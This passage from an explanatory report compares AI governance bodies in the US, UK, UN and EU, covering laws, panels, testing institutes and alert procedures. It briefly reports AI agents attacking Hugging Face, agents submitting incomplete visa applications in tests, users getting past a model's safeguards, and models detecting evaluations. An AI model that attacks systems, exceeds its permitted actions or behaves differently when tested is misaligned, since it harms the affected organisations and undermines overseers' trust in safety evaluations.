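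Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower one, SB 53, before the legislature. It mostly concerned whistleblowers and public computing. Three weeks after the report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting to the bill and cited the working group as his source. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 |
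|---|---|
| Require companies to publish information about safety | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of new frontier models must publish a report on each |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work concerns the most serious risks |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
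| Make room for outside evaluation and protect evaluators from legal threats | Developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Set thresholds that can change with the technology | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; a state department will suggest updates each year |

The law includes little of the verification called for in the motto. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. California therefore requires large companies to disclose their safety practices, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but has nobody inside the companies to check those disclosures.

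The working group probably influenced the law, since Wiener rewrote his bill to match its report. But he would almost certainly have tried again to pass a law without the group. The report may have helped him most politically, because Newsom had chosen its authors and would have found it harder to reject a bill based on their principles than the previous one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

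The federal government may yet weaken such laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A newer task force, announced in November, has taken over that work, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its duties include advising on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

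### Executives on the President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which criticised forensic science in 2016, gets new members under each president. President Trump named 13 in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Safra Catz, who served on the earlier national security commission, among the members. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's main adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office.

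Twelve of the 13 members of President Trump's new science panel are technology executives, and at least nine of the 13 are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. The remaining member is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who won a Nobel prize in 2025. Seven of the 13 members in Trump's first term were academics, compared with 19 of the 28 under President Biden. Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, told the magazine that a council usually reflects the president's priorities, which in this case are AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. Trump can still appoint up to 11 more members.

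The White House said in March that the council would concentrate on what new technologies mean for American workers, but in October the administration asked it for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report is to cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and the control and accountability of models.

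The membership looks poorly suited to two of the three. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, had complained in March that the council had no biologists. On the control of models, Zuckerberg and Huang run two of the companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord, and Brin co-founded a third. A council without people who know how AI companies work might give impractical advice, but these members would be judging rules for their own companies. The Google executive on the Cyber Safety Review Board could stand aside from its inquiry into Microsoft, but that is difficult when a report covers the whole industry.

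Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, do most of the drafting for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). They could find biologists to consult, but the council's members decide what it endorses.

Because PCAST advises the President, the law requires the government to answer its public reports within a year. This duty applies only once the council submits its report publicly, which it does not seem to have done by early December 2026.

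### The Super Intelligence Force

The request to PCAST came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

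These officials run their own agencies, so the Force can do more than advise. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers. But because all its members are federal employees, the Force need not meet in public or keep minutes that outsiders can read. Its recommendations go to the President, and Congress has no formal role. They are due within 120 days, which means by early or mid-February 2027, depending on whether the count starts with Trump's announcement or with the adoption of the group's charter on 15 October.

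At the meeting that adopted the charter, the Force also planned a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks, and a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House account mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton sounded more willing to compel companies, telling an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company whose product hacked a website was responsible for the hack. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he explained why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports by citing a recent case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

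Such a reporting rule would resemble California's, but the Force had not announced one by early December. CNA reports that after meeting the Accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House repeated an official assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

Trump's main argument against regulation is that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Clayton is more moderate. He thinks the government needs candid conversations with companies to learn of each new development, and that it can have them without holding the companies back. Companies may well speak more freely to officials who are not about to punish them. But officials defended secrecy about the Fermi reactor with much the same argument, and people living nearby could not tell whether the frankness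 was making them safer.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objects to putting intelligence and defence officials in charge. He argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and sidelines privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Ferguson's presence and the planned committee partly address his concern about consumer protection, but not his concern about secrecy.

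### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The US government already has a body that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies give it access to their models voluntarily.

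Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a struggling organisation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

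Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the arrangement is unconfirmed. Some people think it could help a small, neglected centre win attention and money. Critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry.

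Closeness to the White House does not always spoil advice. It helped President Eisenhower's science advisers on nuclear testing, though it also let officials rewrite the privacy board's first report. The public learned that something was wrong when a board member resigned. The halt in publication therefore seems more serious than the reporting line. Outside researchers can look for signs of interference in the centre's test results only if it publishes them.

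Publication would also help with claims like the one about cryptography, which outsiders must otherwise take on trust.

Funding is the easier problem to fix. IFP, a Washington innovation-policy think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, roughly the budget of its British counterpart, and to let it advise senior officials directly. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre. Companies rarely want more funding for a body that tests their products, but the centre cannot block a model's release, and a company can benefit from a favourable result from a government laboratory.

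Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government tests are for if the administration is also encouraging companies to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government laboratory could test several companies' models in the same way and compare them, which an evaluator working inside one company cannot do. The laboratory would need equal access to every company, but each now decides how much to give.

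### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is larger but has the same weakness. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation inside a government department. It has built enough expertise that companies let it test some of their models before release, and it publishes much of its research.

No law requires the companies to cooperate with the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that a company can refuse access to a new model or keep quiet about an incident. It adds that if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company decides. The committee also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

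A legal right of access would help up to a point. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and British law applies to them mainly when they do business in Britain. A company could respond to a demanding test by selling its new model elsewhere first. The law would have even less effect on open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese developers, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall the copies.

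The institute showed in November 2026 that it could be heard without legal powers. On 29 November its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. Their published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. The directors believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

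On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees, and published the letter that afternoon. He announced four principles for AI and a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The letter may not have changed Burnham's mind. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* records that he had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. A letter that arrives the day before a planned announcement can be a symbolic use of expertise, in Weiss's sense. But the institute had already been briefing the government, and Burnham named it as one of the sources of his new position. The most likely explanation is that the institute's advice persuaded him over time and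 the letter gave him something to quote.

Recent cyber-attacks also made ministers more receptive. One had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### The science council's letter on AI sovereignty

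The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government on science policy, had written about AI in October. Its letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, dealt mostly with dependence on foreign companies. The council warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Cyprus Mail lists its main proposals:

- appoint one person in government to coordinate policy on AI sovereignty
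- invest in skills, data and computing
- test AI systems in areas such as health, education and national security
- keep access to the world's best models while building some capacity at home
- explore a British model under public control, for researchers, start-ups and public services

The government did not comment immediately. Most of these proposals would have ministers spend money or reorganise their own departments, which they can do without having to overcome resistance from AI companies. The proposals also matter indirectly for safety, because a government that relies on a few foreign companies for important services would find it harder to threaten one of them with a ban.

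### Ministers set the risk, scientists supply the evidence

The Commons select committee has 11 MPs from three parties and is chaired by Liam Byrne of Labour. Its inquiry into AI safety began on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left. According to the committee's account in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it immediately put their testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials. Many advisory bodies hear from companies and critics on different days, or do not hear from critics at all.

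*Guardrails for growth* came out five weeks later, on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, from the lack of any definition of acceptable risk to weak protection for whistleblowers, and asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains how the committee would divide the work:

| Who | What they would do |
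|---|---|
| Ministers, who answer to Parliament | Decide which risks society should accept |
| The AI Security Institute | Supply the technical evidence |
| A new regulator, separate from the institute | Require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or tests, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service |

Under the committee's plan, experts would describe the danger and officials would decide how much of it to accept, much as Harvey Brooks wanted for reactors. A minister who accepted a risk would have to do so openly and could not present the choice as purely scientific.

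Keeping the regulator separate also protects the institute's access. A company may be less willing to show researchers an embarrassing result if those researchers can also suspend the company's services. However, a separate regulator would need its own technical staff or would have to rely on the institute's judgement.

The line between evidence and values is harder to draw in practice. Someone must decide which dangers to test for and how much evidence is enough, and those choices shape the findings before any minister sees them. David Nutt lost his post in a dispute over where that line lay, and the institute's researchers could face a similar dispute because they work inside a government department. A minister who had accepted a level of risk might not welcome a new study suggesting that it was too high. The committee says the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what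 evidence, and how anyone can challenge them.

### The government's response so far

In September, before the hearings, Byrne had asked about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit them to any of these. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*. By convention it has two months to reply, until about 18 January 2027.

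Burnham's four principles are the nearest thing to an answer. They are human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Byrne (2026) says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, his commentary on the session, that the committee's report had set out many of these principles. The two do overlap, particularly on reporting incidents and independent checks. But the overlap is evidence of agreement more than of influence, because Burnham credited the institute, the AI companies and other leaders when Byrne questioned him, and any adviser worried about AI in late 2026 might have proposed similar principles.

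The main difference is that the committee wants a regulator that can stop a company, whereas Burnham's office said that he had asked companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Byrne pressed him on whether that would work, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that some people in the companies were worried and wanted governments to step in. That may be true, but a company can want rules for the whole industry and still resist a particular inspection.

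### How the eight bodies compare

| Body | Authority | Access | Members | Publication | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Advisory | Classified briefings | 15, of whom members of Congress chose 12 | Full reports | Congress adopted part of its advice in defence acts |
| California working group | Advisory | Published evidence | Three leaders, whom the governor chose, and other scholars | Draft and final report | SB 53, three months later |
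| PCAST | Advisory | Whatever agencies and companies provide | 12 executives and one academic | No AI risk report by early December | The President must answer a public report within a year |
| Super Intelligence Force | Members can use their own agencies' powers | Government intelligence and companies' reports | Senior officials | Summaries of meetings | The President decides |
| CAISSI | None over companies | Voluntary | Federal staff under an acting director | Stopped by August 2026 | No announced duty |
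| AI Security Institute | None over companies | Voluntary | Government researchers | Research and the November letter | The prime minister quoted the letter in public |
| Council for Science and Technology | Advisory | Little needed for its October letter | Outside experts | Letter to the minister | No immediate comment |
| Commons business committee | Can question ministers but not make law alone | Witnesses, mostly in public | 11 MPs from three parties | Full report | Formal reply due in January 2027 |

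Only the two testing bodies have examining the models as their main work, and both do it with the companies' permission. Neither had a statutory right of access, so the law does little to explain why they were treated differently in 2026. Britain's institute had more money, permanent directors and a prime minister who wanted to publish its warning. A later prime minister could cut the money, replace the directors and withhold warnings about as easily as the American administration replaced CAISI's director.

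California's working group is the only one of the eight bodies whose advice has become legal duties for AI companies. Three scholars led the group, which had no secret evidence and no power to demand any. The governor had publicly asked for its advice, and a senator had a bill ready to amend.

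## International and European scientific panels on AI

California could impose duties on AI companies because many leading ones are based or do business there. Most governments have much less power over them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

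Other countries can also lose access to these models without warning. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's non-American employees, from some of its AI systems, Rudaw reports. Anthropic responded by switching the systems off worldwide. The order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could get around the safeguards on a model called Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company added new safeguards.

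An international panel could not have reversed that order, but it can influence policy more slowly. Few governments have staff who can test a frontier model, so a shared account of the evidence helps them decide what to buy, what to require in their own markets and what to ask for in negotiations. Legislators and journalists in the United States can also quote it to the companies there. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments have used to negotiate climate treaties since the 1990s. The comparison is limited because nearly every government can cut some emissions on its own territory, while only a few could change how a company trains its models.

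Three panels have tried different designs.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel; a separate team writes the report | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission |
| Main work | A survey of the evidence, published in 2025 and 2026 | An annual report and shorter briefs | Advice on enforcing the EU's AI Act, and alerts about particular models |
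| What can follow | Nothing automatic | Discussion at a UN forum that cannot make rules | The Commission may investigate a company, require changes and impose fines |

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China, India, Britain, the European Union and the UN, but not the United States.

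The nominees commented on drafts, but a team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the report's content. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed the report, as did civil society groups. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, but the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

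The report endorses no policy. Its stated purpose is to help officials with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Choosing between those risks is a political decision, and governments make it differently. China and the European Union both nominated experts to the project, which they probably would not both have done if it told them how to regulate.

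It is hard to find a law or government decision that cites the report as its reason. There is better evidence of conceptual use. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that the first edition recorded broad agreement among experts that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger the release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The experts still disagreed about how large that risk was.

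The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition, including its finding that assurance about safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. But Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent findings.

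### The UN panel and the American objection

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a temporary group of experts on AI, which recommended a permanent scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly created this panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus on 26 August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would discuss the panel's work.

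According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. No country may have more than two members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The panel assesses existing research and cannot set rules or prescribe policy. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes the uses that governments are most likely to keep secret.

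The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said held a senior role at a state-owned bank.

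The American objection overstated the panel's power, because the panel cannot regulate anything. The objection had some basis, since other governments could cite the panel's findings to justify rules for American companies. Two of the panel's members are from the United States, but the vote showed that the government with the most power over frontier AI companies was unlikely to welcome the panel's advice.

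### From the July report to the September brief

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Its main finding was that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them, so a good result may not show how a model will behave after release.

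The panel also found that private companies developed 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. It reported that developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. The evidence on jobs was conflicting. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel suggested that the same technology might have different effects under different institutions.

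At the launch, Guterres drew a political lesson from the report and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The report was on the programme of the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every UN member could take part, but the Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules, so no government or company would have had to act on the report even if it had been well received there. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

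In September the panel's first thematic brief examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said researchers had long warned that control could fail if an AI system had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

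The panel published this brief about ten weeks after the attack, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. But thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's mandate also doesn't let it demand records from OpenAI, so it has to rely on what the company and other investigators disclose.

### Independence from governments and companies

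Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, says countries disagreed over how much governments should be involved in the panel. Developing countries wanted some role in guiding it and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, though scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. This process is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later.

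The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The UN gave the panel more independence. It says nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings, and it let the panel write most of its own procedures.

The UN panel's ties to companies are a harder problem. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, Oweke reports. The panel includes Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Such members have knowledge that few academics have, but the public may discount what they say even when they are right. On the day the September brief came out, Barral told reporters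 that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, made a similar point at the same event, and her remark was harder to dismiss because she does not work for an AI company.

The day after the Geneva meeting, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it managed conflicts of interest. The panel had named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it had not said how much each gave or on what conditions, and it had not published declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues added that none of this was evidence of capture.

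They also criticised the panel for presenting a "broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreement. The panel did set out conflicting studies, as it did on jobs, but readers cannot tell which findings its members disputed. They fairly complained that the panel relied on developers' evidence while warning against doing so, but this problem is hard to fix. Companies hold most of the evidence, and without it the panel could say little about the newest models. The panel could at least mark which findings depend on a company's own tests.

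The complaint became more specific on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Sharing a donor with a company is a weaker tie than working for it, and a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding. But the panel had just published a brief about OpenAI, and without itemised declarations outsiders had no good way to check whether the ties had influenced it.

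In July the UN's telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission that includes company leaders. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its members. Like the executives on PCAST, the company leaders would be advising on their own businesses, though they could also carry out much of what they agreed on.

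### How a European alert works

The European Union's scientific panel is the only one of the three whose findings can set off legal action against a company. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act also creates the panel to advise the office. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests.

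Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The process has several steps.

1. The panel needs reason to suspect one of two things: that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.
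2. If the panel lacks information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the company. The Commission decides whether to do so.
3. The panel sends a reasoned alert that identifies a contact at the company, describes the facts and explains the concern.
4. The Commission informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to assess the matter. It can demand documents from the company. If the alert concerns a model that the Commission has not yet classed as a systemic risk, it can classify the model, which brings extra duties to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.
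5. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. It can require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do the work.
6. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold talks with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding.
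7. A company that refuses information, access or a required measure can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The panel's own power ends at the third step. The word "may" in Article 90 leaves the Commission free to do nothing, and the article does not require it to publish the alert or explain its inaction. An American energy secretary, by contrast, must explain any decision to reject advice from the nuclear safety board. The Commission also chooses the panel's members. Even so, an alert would create a written record that the Commission had been warned, which could embarrass it if harm followed.

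The Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the panel is willing to issue one, because Article 90 had applied only since 2 August and an alert could reach the Commission without the public knowing.

The procedure gives the panel some influence over American and Chinese companies, because few of them want to lose European customers. But a company could still release a model elsewhere first, as with British rules. The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react to a fine or recall, and the panel can do little about that.

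### Whether panels should recommend policy

The UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses. One reason for the restriction is that governments that disagree about regulation can still support the same survey of evidence. Another is the democratic argument that people who answer to voters should decide which risks are acceptable. The restriction may also protect the scientists from the accusation of campaigning over which David Nutt lost his post.

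Some critics think the distinction is false. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political. He objects that the UN panel warns about a few companies' power while encouraging countries to adopt AI, which would make them more dependent on those companies. The July report partly supports his argument, because it suggests national safety institutes, more investment in local computing and a global fund for AI that Guterres had proposed. It usually says that such steps "may help", which is still a mild recommendation.

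In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that even the panel's definition of AI is political. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention people. Salvaggio worries that officials who adopt this wording will overlook the developers' responsibility. The risk seems modest, since the panel says elsewhere in its report that private companies often make the decisions about training, safeguards and release.

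Bommasani wants scientists to try to agree on what the evidence about AI means, a step between surveying that evidence and recommending policy. He was first author of the California working group's report and helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. He distinguishes reaching agreement from producing evidence and summarising it. In his view, the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well, but nobody is getting scientists to agree on what it means. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take this on. It could set up a standing working group, encourage papers that try to resolve disputes, and hold debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after.

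He borrows his method from the IPCC, whose authors meet repeatedly and look for reasoned agreement instead of voting. When they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and may describe the competing interpretations. Governments can then see how confident the scientists are, which a vote would not show.

Bommasani answers two objections. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of politics. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that he would start with questions that depend on expertise. Others think AI researchers are too divided, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others expect it to be an ordinary technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure.

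Two other difficulties, which he acknowledges, are more serious. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers, but companies would have more money at stake in a dispute over which safety tests a law should require than in a dispute over a paper. Experts seeking agreement can also settle on moderate estimates and leave out extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus statement might give governments the least information about the dangers they most need to understand.

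The proposal is strongest on narrow technical questions that a law has already made important. Bommasani gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers have not agreed on which tests meet that standard. If they did, the AI Office could more easily reject a weak test, and companies selling in Europe might have to change their methods even if no panel recommended a new policy.
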